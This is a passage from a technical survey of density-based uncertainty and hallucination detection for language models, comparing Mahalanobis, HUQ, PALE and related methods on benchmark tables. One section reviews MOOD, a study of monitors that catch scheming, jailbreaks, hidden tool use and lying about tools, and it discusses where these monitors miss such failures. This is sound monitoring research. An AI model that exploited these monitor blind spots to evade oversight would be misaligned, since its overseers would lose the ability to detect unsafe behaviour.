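The mean and covariance come only from tokens in good answers, which makes each distance a single-class score. Vazhentsev and colleagues give two reasons for not using the model's own training data. Developers rarely publish it, and the model may do badly on parts of it anyway. For five datasets, an answer counts as good if it matches the reference exactly. For the other six, its AlignScore has to exceed 0.3. (AlignScore is a number from a separate model that rates how well an answer agrees with the reference.)

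This selection consistently improved the token distances, and it raised PRR by 0.2 to 0.3 on MedQUAD (medical questions) and TruthfulQA. The threshold mattered little except on MedQUAD, where 0.3 was clearly best. A threshold of 0.1 includes tokens from wrong answers, and 0.8 excludes tokens from acceptable ones.

The selection works on whole answers, so a summary with one false name contributes all its tokens, including the false name, if its AlignScore is high enough.

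A relative version subtracts the distance to a background Gaussian, which Vazhentsev and colleagues fitted to the tokens the model generates for general prompts. They report that it consistently improved on the plain distance, but their tables show a less consistent gain. With the regression described below but without sequence probability, the relative version beat the plain distance in 12 of 16 comparisons on Llama and in 8 of 16 on Gemma. The gain could be large, as on Gemma's MedQUAD answers, where PRR rose from −0.357 to 0.610 when the answers were graded by word overlap with the reference (ROUGE-L).

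The background correction also helps outside text answers. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) studies models that operate a computer through its screen. In the five reported combinations of model and dataset, the plain distance had AUROCs of 0.386 to 0.506, and the relative distance had AUROCs of 0.681 to 0.859.

### A regression over the layers

For Llama, each answer now has 32 average distances, one per layer. The middle layers usually gave the best single distance, but on some tasks the last layer did, so Vazhentsev and colleagues used a regression to weight all 32. Distances at neighbouring layers are highly correlated, which makes the weights of an ordinary linear regression unstable. To avoid this, they first reduced the distances to ten principal components.

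The regression predicts the negative of the answer's quality, so a high output means high uncertainty. It has ten weights and an intercept, far fewer parameters than a linear probe on one hidden state. Results changed little with more than five components, and ten or twenty worked best on most datasets.

Most of the method's parameters are in the Gaussians. Each layer's covariance has 8.4 million distinct entries, and the relative version needs two matrices per layer. Llama's 64 inverse covariances would take about 4.3 gigabytes if stored in full as 32-bit numbers.

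### Why the training answers are split

The training procedure has five steps:

1. Split the training answers into two parts, $\mathcal{T}_1$ and $\mathcal{T}_2$.
2. Fit each layer's mean and covariance to the tokens of the good answers in $\mathcal{T}_1$.
3. Compute the layer distances for all the answers in $\mathcal{T}_2$, good and bad.
4. Fit the regression to those distances and the answers' quality.
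5. Refit the means and covariances on all the training answers, and keep the regression's weights.

Without the split, the regression would learn from distances that look much more informative than they are. A Gaussian lies closer to the points used to fit it than to new points from the same source. If it is fitted to 10,000 independent tokens with 4,096 coordinates each, the average distance is 4,096 for those tokens but about 6,900 for new tokens from the same distribution.

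The density is fitted only to good answers. If the regression were trained on those same answers along with bad ones, the good answers would have distances near 4,096 and the bad ones near 6,900, even if their hidden states didn't differ at all. The regression would then give the distances a large weight, but they wouldn't help on new answers, where both kinds would average 6,900. Using $\mathcal{T}_2$ avoids this problem because none of its answers, good or bad, were used to fit the density.

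Refitting the Gaussians in the fifth step makes them more accurate but creates a small mismatch with the regression, which was trained on larger distances. If refitting doubles the tokens to 20,000, the average distance of a new token drops from about 6,900 to 5,200. This hardly affects a ranking by distances alone, because the distances for all answers shrink by about the same factor. When the regression also uses sequence probability, the distances have somewhat less influence than they did in training.

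### Two ways to add the sequence probability

The simpler way is to give the regression one more feature, the probability of the whole answer. This suits short answers better than long ones. If each of a hundred tokens has probability 0.8, the whole answer has probability of about $2 \times 10^{-10}$. On long answers the feature is therefore nearly zero whether the model was fairly sure or very unsure, and a linear regression can make little use of it.

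Hybrid uncertainty quantification (HUQ), which dates from 2023 and work on text classification, uses ranks instead. As Agnimo and colleagues explain, a distance and a probability-based score have such different scales that one can't simply average them. Let $U_p$ be one minus the sequence probability, $U_d$ the regression's output from the distances, and $R(u, \mathcal{T})$ the position of $u$ among the sorted scores in a set $\mathcal{T}$. The set $\mathcal{T}_{\text{ID}}$ contains the answers in $\mathcal{T}_2$ with $U_d \le \delta_{\min}$. Then

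$$U_{\text{HUQ}} = \begin{cases} R(U_p, \mathcal{T}_{\text{ID}}) & \text{if } U_d \le \delta_{\min} \text{ and } U_p \le \delta_{\max} \\ R(U_p, \mathcal{T}_2) & \text{if } U_d \le \delta_{\min} \text{ and } U_p > \delta_{\max} \\ (1-\alpha)R(U_d, \mathcal{T}_2) + \alpha R(U_p, \mathcal{T}_2) & \text{if } U_d > \delta_{\min} \end{cases}$$

Suppose $\mathcal{T}_2$ has 1,000 answers, 600 of them in $\mathcal{T}_{\text{ID}}$, and $\alpha = 0.5$. An answer with a low $U_d$ and a middling probability might rank 300th among the 600 and score 300. If its probability were so low that it ranked 900th among all 1,000, it would score 900. An answer with a high $U_d$ that ranks 800th by distance and 400th by probability scores 600.

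*Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts* (2025) describes the method as combining epistemic uncertainty, from the density score, with aleatoric uncertainty, from the probability. This interpretation fits a plain distance, but it fits $U_d$ less well because $U_d$ comes from a regression trained on answer quality.

Tuning on $\mathcal{T}_2$ sets the two thresholds and $\alpha$, and it can effectively remove the distances from the score. With plain distances on Gemma, HUQ had a ROUGE-L PRR of −0.527 on PubMedQA (questions about medical research) and −0.388 on MedQUAD, almost the same as sequence probability alone (−0.526 and −0.389). The threshold probably put nearly every answer in the group where only the probability is used.

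### Results on eleven datasets

Vazhentsev and colleagues compared their two combined methods with 12 others on 11 datasets. They used two quality measures for five of the datasets and one for the rest, which makes 16 comparisons per model. On Llama, the regression with probability had the best mean rank, 2.94, followed by HUQ with 3.44. SAPLMA, the small neural network trained on hidden states, had 5.50, and maximum sequence probability had 7.81. These four methods came in the same order on Gemma, with mean ranks of 3.31, 3.62, 5.19 and 8.81.

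Mean ranks don't show how large the differences are, so these are the PRRs on Llama, with accuracy as the quality measure for GSM8K and MMLU and AlignScore for the rest. All the distances are relative ones, and the two rows of averages are computed from the published tables.

| Dataset | Sequence probability | SAPLMA | Distances only | Distances and probability | HUQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum (summaries) | −0.128 | 0.129 | 0.181 | 0.179 | 0.187 |
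| SamSum (summaries) | 0.218 | 0.313 | 0.282 | 0.408 | 0.297 |
| CNN/DailyMail (summaries) | 0.096 | 0.179 | −0.004 | 0.016 | 0.048 |
| PubMedQA | −0.011 | 0.155 | 0.213 | 0.202 | 0.211 |
| MedQUAD | 0.356 | 0.490 | 0.559 | 0.575 | 0.506 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.277 | 0.112 | 0.251 | 0.353 | 0.308 |
| CoQA | 0.450 | 0.082 | 0.324 | 0.419 | 0.450 |
| SciQ | 0.582 | 0.388 | 0.542 | 0.542 | 0.653 |
| TriviaQA | 0.687 | 0.522 | 0.394 | 0.702 | 0.646 |
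| GSM8K | 0.380 | 0.598 | 0.606 | 0.642 | 0.592 |
| MMLU | 0.405 | 0.481 | 0.504 | 0.816 | 0.609 |
| Average, Llama | 0.301 | 0.314 | 0.350 | 0.441 | 0.410 |
| Average, Gemma | 0.289 | 0.368 | 0.373 | 0.473 | 0.443 |

The repair works, since the distances alone now beat sequence probability on average, whereas the averaged-state distance scored near zero. The fairest comparison with SAPLMA also uses the "Distances only" column, because SAPLMA doesn't receive the probability either. The distances beat SAPLMA on eight datasets with Llama but only five with Gemma, where the averages are practically equal. Much of the combined methods' lead over SAPLMA therefore comes from the probability, and adding it to SAPLMA might have closed most of the gap.

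The regression can also do worse than either of its inputs alone. With plain distances on Llama's SciQ answers, PRR was 0.385 for the distances, 0.582 for the probability and 0.178 for the regression that used both. The regression minimises the squared error in predicted quality, which isn't guaranteed to improve the ranking.

### Single claims, training size and cost

A long answer can mix true and false claims, so Vazhentsev and colleagues also scored each claim separately in text from Mistral 7B. SAPLMA had an AUROC of 0.489, no better than chance. The regression on relative distances reached 0.647, slightly better than using the probability of the claim's tokens, which reached 0.620.

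The strongest existing score, claim-conditioned probability, had an AUROC of 0.716. At each token, it looks at the alternatives the model might have written and measures the share of their probability that goes to ones that keep the claim's meaning. Adding this score to the regression raised the AUROC to 0.739, and HUQ reached 0.750. So on single claims, the distances are useful as a supplement to other scores but mediocre on their own.

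The full training sets had 2,000 to 5,000 answers, except for TruthfulQA's, which had 408. On most datasets, training on 200 to 500 answers gave only slightly worse results. On MedQUAD, GSM8K and MMLU, the combined methods clearly beat sequence probability with fewer than 200. The MMLU result is doubtful as a measure of how much data the whole method needs, because a hundred answers of at most three tokens give no more than 300 token states, too few for an invertible covariance matrix in 4,096 dimensions. Either the Gaussians were fitted on more data than the regression, or the software worked around the missing inverse.

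The density method added 5.3% to the running time with HUQ and 7.6% with the probability as a feature. Both versions compute the same distances, so the difference is probably noise. Methods that sample five more answers and compare them added 315% to 700%, while SAPLMA, a direct probe, added 0.04%.

### A dataset left out of training

All these results come from estimators trained and tested on the same dataset. To see what happens when the task changes, Vazhentsev and colleagues trained on 400 answers from each of the other datasets and tested on the one left out. They did this for five datasets on Llama, with AlignScore as the training target throughout:

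| Dataset left out | Sequence probability | SAPLMA | Distances and probability | HUQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SamSum | 0.218 | 0.075 | 0.314 | 0.229 |
| MedQUAD | 0.356 | 0.129 | 0.304 | 0.355 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.277 | 0.009 | 0.122 | 0.283 |
| SciQ | 0.582 | 0.091 | 0.598 | 0.644 |
| MMLU | 0.405 | −0.097 | 0.681 | 0.770 |
| Mean rank of eight methods | 2.29 | 7.00 | 3.00 | 1.71 |

The mean ranks also include ROUGE-L results for SamSum and MedQUAD. The regression with probability, the best method on familiar tasks, now ranks behind probability alone. On TruthfulQA, its PRR fell from 0.353 to 0.122, less than half the PRR of probability alone, which needs no training.

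A likely reason is that the regression learned to tell the datasets apart. Average quality differs between datasets, so a regression trained on a mixture can reduce its error just by recognising the kind of task. That doesn't help it rank answers within a new dataset. The weight on the probability has the same problem, because in a mixture of one-letter answers and summaries, the probability mainly reflects the answer's length.

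HUQ still depends on the regression, but only through ranks and one threshold, so the regression's errors do less damage. On MedQUAD and TruthfulQA, it scores within 0.006 of the sequence probability. Its lead in mean rank comes mostly from SciQ and MMLU, so few datasets support the "strong generalization to out-of-domain data" that Vazhentsev and colleagues claim in their abstract. HUQ scored higher on MMLU when MMLU was left out of training (0.770) than when it was included (0.609), so the tuning on $\mathcal{T}_2$ was evidently far from optimal.

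### An independent retest

Stacey and colleagues tested the same estimators with the amount of training data held constant and the training data increasingly unlike the test data. These are average PRRs for Llama's short answers to SciQ, TriviaQA and CoQA, with relative distances:

| Training data | Sequence probability | SAPLMA, middle layer | Distances and probability | HUQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
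| Same dataset | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Several others, including the same task | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| One other, same task | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.05 | −0.08 |
| Several others, different task | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

HUQ no longer beats the sequence probability once the dataset changes. Of the trained methods, only the version with plain distances beats the sequence probability in any setting on Llama or Gemma, and it does so in just one, by 0.59 to 0.57. The test sets here don't include MMLU, where HUQ gained most in the earlier test.

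The third row also shows that ranks offer limited protection, because $\alpha$ and the thresholds are learned too. If the distances work well on the training dataset, tuning gives them a large share of the score, and HUQ then does poorly on datasets where they fail. Stacey and colleagues found that linear probes can still do well when trained on each dataset separately. The information remains in the hidden states, but its relation to correctness changes with the dataset.

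SAPLMA also did much better in this test than in the original one. It had an average PRR of 0.32 on Llama for the long answers from XSum, CNN/DailyMail and PubMedQA when the training and test data came from the same dataset, compared with 0.17 for the regression with probability. In Vazhentsev and colleagues' tables, SAPLMA averages only 0.15 on those three datasets. Stacey and colleagues averaged the hidden states over the whole answer before training the network, whereas SAPLMA originally used the last token. If Vazhentsev and colleagues also used the last token, they compared their method with a weak version of SAPLMA. When the training and test data came from different datasets, every trained method fell close to chance on long answers.

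Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, who also developed the token distances, have since worked on a method that needs no labels. In *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025), they note that trained scores need costly annotations and often fail on other tasks. Their method combines token probabilities with the attention from each token to the one before it. In certain attention heads, this attention drops when the model writes something false.

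### Density against a neural network

None of these experiments isolates the difference between density estimation and linear regression. SAPLMA is a neural network that takes the hidden state at one layer as input. The density method uses a linear regression to combine distances from all layers, and its best versions also include the sequence probability. A difference in PRR could come from any of these choices.

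A cleaner test would fit the same regularised linear regression to the token distances and to the averaged hidden states, using the same layers and training answers. Each regression would be fitted with and without the probability.

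## Fitting without examples of errors, and recognising unfamiliar inputs

The estimators that did best on short and long answers learned from examples of both right and wrong answers. Someone who deploys a new model, or uses an old one for a new task, may not yet have examples of its mistakes. Some density estimators work without such examples, but they then measure how far an answer is from familiar data rather than how likely it is to be wrong.

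### What each estimator needs

| Estimator | Data for fitting |
|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance to all answers, nearest neighbours | Unlabelled activations |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | Unlabelled activations or correct answers, plus a background set |
| Single-class score, from a density model or a layer-to-layer regression | Correct answers only, or incorrect answers only |
| Likelihood-ratio score | Both classes |
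| Direct probe | Both classes |

A direct probe can't learn from correct answers alone. If every label is 1, the logistic loss keeps falling as the offset $b$ rises, whatever the activations are. The penalty then keeps every weight at zero, and the probe gives every answer a probability of nearly 1.

A density model fitted to correct answers needs no examples of errors. *Mechanistic anomaly detection*, a related line of safety research, uses the same set-up. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) computed the mean and covariance of each layer's activations on a trusted set of examples, then measured how far the activations for new inputs lay from that mean.

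One can even set a threshold without examples of errors, by choosing the distance that 99% of held-out correct answers stay below. The estimator will then wrongly flag about 1% of correct answers, but measuring how many errors it catches requires examples of errors. Choosing the best layer or the most informative neurons also requires them, which is why the "single-class" scores of Dakhmouche and colleagues needed labels for their last step.

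Unlabelled activations are even easier to collect, since nobody has to check the answers, but an estimator fitted to them treats the more common kind of answer as normal. Suppose a model gets 70% of questions right, and the mean activations for correct and incorrect answers differ by $\delta$. The overall mean lies $0.3\delta$ from the mean for correct answers and $0.7\delta$ from the mean for incorrect ones, so errors look slightly more unusual. If the model gets only 30% right, correct answers look more unusual, and the score wrongly ranks them as more uncertain than errors.

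### Distance from familiar answers

Irrelevant directions can make the distance almost useless, even when the distribution of correct answers is known exactly. Suppose hidden states with 4,096 coordinates follow one Gaussian for correct answers and another for incorrect ones, with the same covariance and means two standard deviations apart. The likelihood ratio has an AUROC of 0.92. The squared distance from the correct-answer mean has an AUROC of only 0.51, because it averages 4,096 for correct answers and 4,100 for incorrect ones, with a standard deviation of about 91 in both groups.

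Keeping only ten directions that preserve the difference between the means would give averages of 10 and 14 and an AUROC of about 0.7. But finding those directions usually requires labels for both classes.

An example with two answers shows how the estimators differ. A model is asked an ordinary question, the capital of Australia, and wrongly answers "Sydney". Asked in Swahili for the capital of Kenya, it correctly answers "Nairobi", but the estimators were fitted only on English data. In this example, the first coordinate of a hidden state measures how unlike English the question is, and the second separates correct answers from incorrect ones. Correct answers in the fitting data average (0, 1) and incorrect ones (0, −1). The two groups are the same size, and within each group the coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. The hidden state is (0, −0.5) for "Sydney" and (6, 1)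 for "Nairobi".

| Score | "Sydney" (familiar, wrong) | "Nairobi" (unfamiliar, right) | Ranked as more uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance from all answers | 0.125 | 36.5 | "Nairobi" |
| Squared distance from correct answers | 2.25 | 36 | "Nairobi" |
| Relative distance (correct answers minus all answers) | 2.125 | −0.5 | "Sydney" |
| Log-likelihood ratio | −1 | 2 | "Sydney" |
| Direct probe, probability of being correct | 0.27 | 0.88 | "Sydney" |

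The plain distances depend almost entirely on the language. The relative distance subtracts that effect and gets the order right, as do the likelihood ratio and the probe. These coordinates don't determine the score of a layer-to-layer regression, which would be ordinary for "Nairobi" if its layer updates followed the usual pattern.

But ignoring the language is risky. The fitting data contains no errors in Swahili, so a wrong answer in Swahili might also have the state (6, 1), and the probe would still give it a probability of 0.88. Only the plain distances show that the probe is extrapolating.

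A real probe also won't ignore the first coordinate completely. If it mistakenly gave that coordinate a weight of −0.5, the log odds of a typical English answer would change by only about 0.5, so the error might not show up in the training data. For "Nairobi", the same weight would lower the log odds by 3 and the probability from 0.88 to 0.27.

What counts as unfamiliar also depends on the fitting data. Agnimo and colleagues fitted their distances separately for each task, so the reference data for questions about things that don't exist consisted of other such questions. Distance from those questions can't show that the thing in a new question is made up, which may be one reason the distances did so badly on that task.

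### New kinds of misbehaviour

Distance should be more useful when new kinds of errors also look unfamiliar. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, using safe and unsafe conversations instead of correct and incorrect answers. Their benchmark, MOOD, has 85,164 labelled training conversations and seven test sets with failures that are not in the training data.

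They started with a guard model, a language model they fine-tuned on safe and unsafe conversations to recognise the unsafe ones. They then fitted a Gaussian to its final-layer activations, using only the safe conversations, and added the Mahalanobis distance to the guard model's score. They gave the distance the largest weight that didn't make the guard model miss more of the familiar unsafe conversations, so the combined monitor does need examples of failures. As an alternative to the distance, they used perplexity under another language model, which they trained to predict the text of safe conversations.

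These are the percentages of unsafe conversations caught with Gemma 2 9B, at a threshold that flags 1% of familiar safe ones:

| Failure | Guard model | With Mahalanobis distance | With perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training) | 46.3 | 64.7 | 61.1 |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6 | 2.7 | 0.1 |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8 | 8.5 | 0.1 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.1 |
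| Scheming | 37.1 | 47.7 | 45.7 |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9 | 53.8 | 58.6 |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7 | 87.8 | 88.1 |
| Average of the seven | 31.3 | 38.1 | 36.3 |

The published averages (38.8, 44.8 and 43.1) are higher because they also count the familiar unsafe conversations. Across six models, adding the distance raised the published average by 2.6 to 7.6 points, and on five of them it helped more than adding perplexity did. The main comparison always combines the distance with the guard model, so it supports using the distance as an addition but doesn't show that the distance would be a good monitor by itself.

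Another approach is to collect more kinds of failure. Feng and colleagues trained guard models on six of the seven test sets and tested them on the remaining one. For Gemma 2 2B, this raised detection of scheming from 14% to 70%, but detection of sycophancy only from 36% to 43%. Six guard models that had each trained on a single extra set together caught 50% of the sycophancy cases, though counting a detection by any of the six allows more false alarms and so somewhat favours them in this comparison. Labelled failures of other kinds therefore help detect some new kinds of failure, but not reliably all of them.

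### The false alarms

Feng and colleagues also translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model flagged none of them on its own, 10.9% with perplexity, and 98.4% with the Mahalanobis distance. The last result is the same error that the plain distances produced with "Nairobi".

They fixed most of this by adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the data for the Gaussian. False alarms on Swahili fell to 7.6%, and the average detection rate for unsafe conversations stayed at 44.8%. So few examples can have such a large effect because they add variance in exactly the direction where the data had almost none. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the fitting data has the same unusual displacement, and that displacement had a squared distance of $d^2$, the new squared distance is

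$$\frac{d^2}{1+\varepsilon d^2}$$

which can never exceed $1/\varepsilon$. With 20 such conversations among 40,000, a squared distance of 10,000 would fall to about 1,700.

With the fix, their language would no longer make harmful conversations in Swahili stand out either. The test sets contain no such conversations, so the unchanged detection rate doesn't show whether the monitor became worse at detecting them.

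### Feature collapse

A density model can only detect differences that are preserved in the activations. Learning to tell cats from dogs doesn't require a network to represent whether a picture shows an animal, so the network may give a picture of a car the same activations as a cat. This is an example of feature collapse, and fitting the density model to more data can't fix it.

In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021), Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues tried to discourage image classifiers from mapping very different images to the same point. They combined residual connections, which pass each layer's input on to its output, with spectral normalisation, which limits how much a layer can stretch its input. They then fitted one Gaussian per image category to the activations and used the density to recognise unfamiliar images.

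Large language models aren't normally trained with spectral normalisation, but they learn to predict many kinds of text, so they probably discard fewer distinctions between inputs. The Swahili result is evidence that some of these distinctions survive even fine-tuning. The guard model didn't need to represent a conversation's language to judge its safety, yet the language mostly determined the distance.

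Feng and colleagues did see signs of collapse. They plotted the activations of a guard model based on Qwen2.5-32B along their main directions of variation. The familiar conversations fell mostly along one line, from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling responses fell along the same line, although the training data excluded both. They suggest that the model had merged distinctions that didn't matter in training.

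They also report that the distance helped most on the test sets farthest from the line, but this is true only of relative gains. Detection of insecure code rose from 0% to 3.2%, an infinite relative gain, while detection of sycophancy rose by 6.5 percentage points, from 55.7% to 62.2%. Most examples in the sets that looked most unusual in the plot therefore still went undetected, perhaps because the guard model scored them as safe with such high confidence that the distance couldn't outweigh its score.

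With Gemma 2 9B, distances from the guard model's last token raised the published average from 38.8% to 44.8%, while those from the original model's raised it only to 39.4%. If fine-tuning had caused a serious collapse, the original model's distances should have worked better. As with BERT, training seems to have removed more irrelevant variation than useful information.

A low detection rate can come from collapse or from thousands of other directions obscuring the useful ones. A linear probe trained on the same activations to separate unfamiliar conversations from familiar ones could show which. If the probe succeeds where the distance fails, the activations contain the information and the density model fails to use it.

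### Making the missing errors

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bolster Hallucination Detection via Prompt-Guided Data Augmentation*, get around the shortage of labelled errors by having a language model write them. Their method, PALE, prompts a commercial model to write a true answer and a false answer to each question. The model under test reads both, and PALE fits one Gaussian to its activations on the true answers and another to those on the false ones. The score for a new answer with activations $h$ is

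$$\text{MD}_{\text{false}}(h) - \text{MD}_{\text{true}}(h)$$

so a high score means that the answer is closer to the true ones. (The text of the paper describes the sign the other way round.) To keep the covariances manageable, PALE uses only the five directions along which each group varies most.

Li and colleagues compared PALE with 11 other methods on three models and four question-answering datasets. PALE had the highest AUROC in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. Both exceptions were on Llama's answers. On TruthfulQA, PALE scored 0.732 and asking Llama to judge its own answer scored 0.818. On CoQA, PALE scored 0.579 and perplexity scored 0.698.

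Using both Gaussians improved AUROC on TruthfulQA by an average of 11.7% over using only the Gaussian for true answers, and by 39.0% over using only the one for false answers. A question may have many more kinds of wrong answers than right answers, which would make the false answers hard to describe with a single Gaussian. On MMLU, however, density models of correct and incorrect answers did about equally well.

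PALE also beat a direct classifier on all four datasets. Li and colleagues attribute this to multilayer classifiers overfitting such data, but a well-regularised linear probe might not overfit, and it could learn from the same artificial labels. Density estimators lose the advantage of not needing examples of errors once artificial ones are available.

Artificial errors also have to resemble real ones. In the pilot by Lee and colleagues, the mean difference learned from supplied answers did no better than chance on answers the model wrote itself. PALE was also tested on the model's own answers, and every AUROC was above 0.5, so its artificial answers were at least partly realistic.

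### Comparing an answer with its own prompt

If the prompt contains the documents that the answer should rely on, they can serve as the reference. *Probabilistic Distances-Based Hallucination Detection in LLMs with RAG* (Oblovatny, Kuleshova and colleagues, 2025) treats the activations of the prompt's tokens and the response's tokens as two samples and measures how different they are using the maximum mean discrepancy. The square of this discrepancy is the sum of the average similarities within each sample, minus twice the average similarity between the samples. If the average similarity is 0.6 within each sample and 0.5 between them, the squared discrepancy is 0.2. If the similarity between samples drops to 0.3, the squared discrepancy rises to 0.6.

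Values of this measure aren't directly comparable between long and short responses, so the method recomputes it 2,048 times with random weights on the tokens and checks how often the result is as large as the original value. It averages the results over at most six attention heads. Choosing the heads requires labels, but these can come from pairs of sentences marked for whether one contradicts the other, so the method doesn't strictly need examples of a model's own errors.

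With heads chosen on labelled responses from Mistral-7B, the method's AUROC was 0.93 on SQuAD (questions about a passage), 0.69 on questions with web documents and 0.60 on news summaries. Scoring responses by their highest token entropy gave 0.75, 0.68 and 0.60 on the same tasks. The method suits only answers that should stay close to the prompt, because a correct answer to a trivia question, for example, has to add something the question doesn't contain.

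### Deciding when not to answer

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, use distances to decide when a model should say "I don't know". The decision rule works with any uncertainty score. One scores $n$ calibration answers, sets a threshold that a share $1-\alpha$ of them stay below, and lets the model answer a new question only if its score is below the threshold too. If $c$ of the calibration answers are correct, and a share $1-\beta$ of the correct ones pass the threshold, the accuracy of the answers given is at least

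$$\frac{1-\beta}{1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}}\cdot\frac{c}{n}$$

Suppose 500 of 1,000 calibration answers are correct, the model answers half of all questions, and 80% of the correct answers pass. The bound is then about 80%, compared with 50% if the model always answered. The formula uses $c/n$ in place of the model's true accuracy, so the bound is only approximate when the calibration set is small.

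To get a better score, Xu and colleagues describe each generated token by how its hidden state changes from layer to layer. The features include how much the feed-forward part contributes, how far the hidden state rotates, and its angles to the average directions for correctly and incorrectly answered questions. A model with 32 layers has 252 features per token, so the covariance matrix is far smaller than one for the whole hidden state. They fit one Gaussian to tokens from correct answers and another to tokens from incorrect ones, then train boosted decision trees to combine the two Mahalanobis distances with the token's probability.

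On Gemma-3-4B's answers to six datasets, the average AUROC was 0.79, compared with about 0.66 for perplexity and 0.52 for Vazhentsev and colleagues' relative token distance without an added regression. Most of the baselines don't learn from correctness labels, so some of the lead probably comes from the labels.

Xu and colleagues call correctly answered questions "in-distribution" and incorrectly answered ones "out-of-distribution", which makes error and unfamiliarity equivalent by definition. Their method detects resemblance to known errors. It needs many of these errors because half the data goes to fitting the Gaussians and another 30% to training the trees. Its guarantee also assumes that new questions come from the same source as the calibration questions, so it doesn't cover truly unfamiliar ones.

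### Probes on unfamiliar datasets

A direct probe doesn't indicate when an input is unlike its training data, so its accuracy on such inputs matters all the more. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) trained probes on one dataset and tested them on others. Many of the transferred probes scored above chance, but token probabilities, which need no training, achieved most of the same gain. Transfer worked better between tasks that require similar skills, such as recalling facts. They concluded that models have several task-dependent signals of truthfulness rather than one universal signal.

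Later tests, including those by Stacey and colleagues and by Cho and colleagues, mostly gave similar results, and adding density scores didn't solve the problem in the leave-one-dataset-out tests on long answers. PALE appears to be an exception. Li and colleagues report an average AUROC of about 72% when they fitted it on one dataset and tested it on another with Llama, close to the average of 74% when they used the same dataset for both.

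The drop may be small because PALE pairs true and false answers, so the two groups don't differ in question difficulty, or because it uses few dimensions, which also helped the probe of Cho and colleagues to transfer. Fitting a small regularised probe to PALE's artificial answers would show whether the density model contributes to the transfer.
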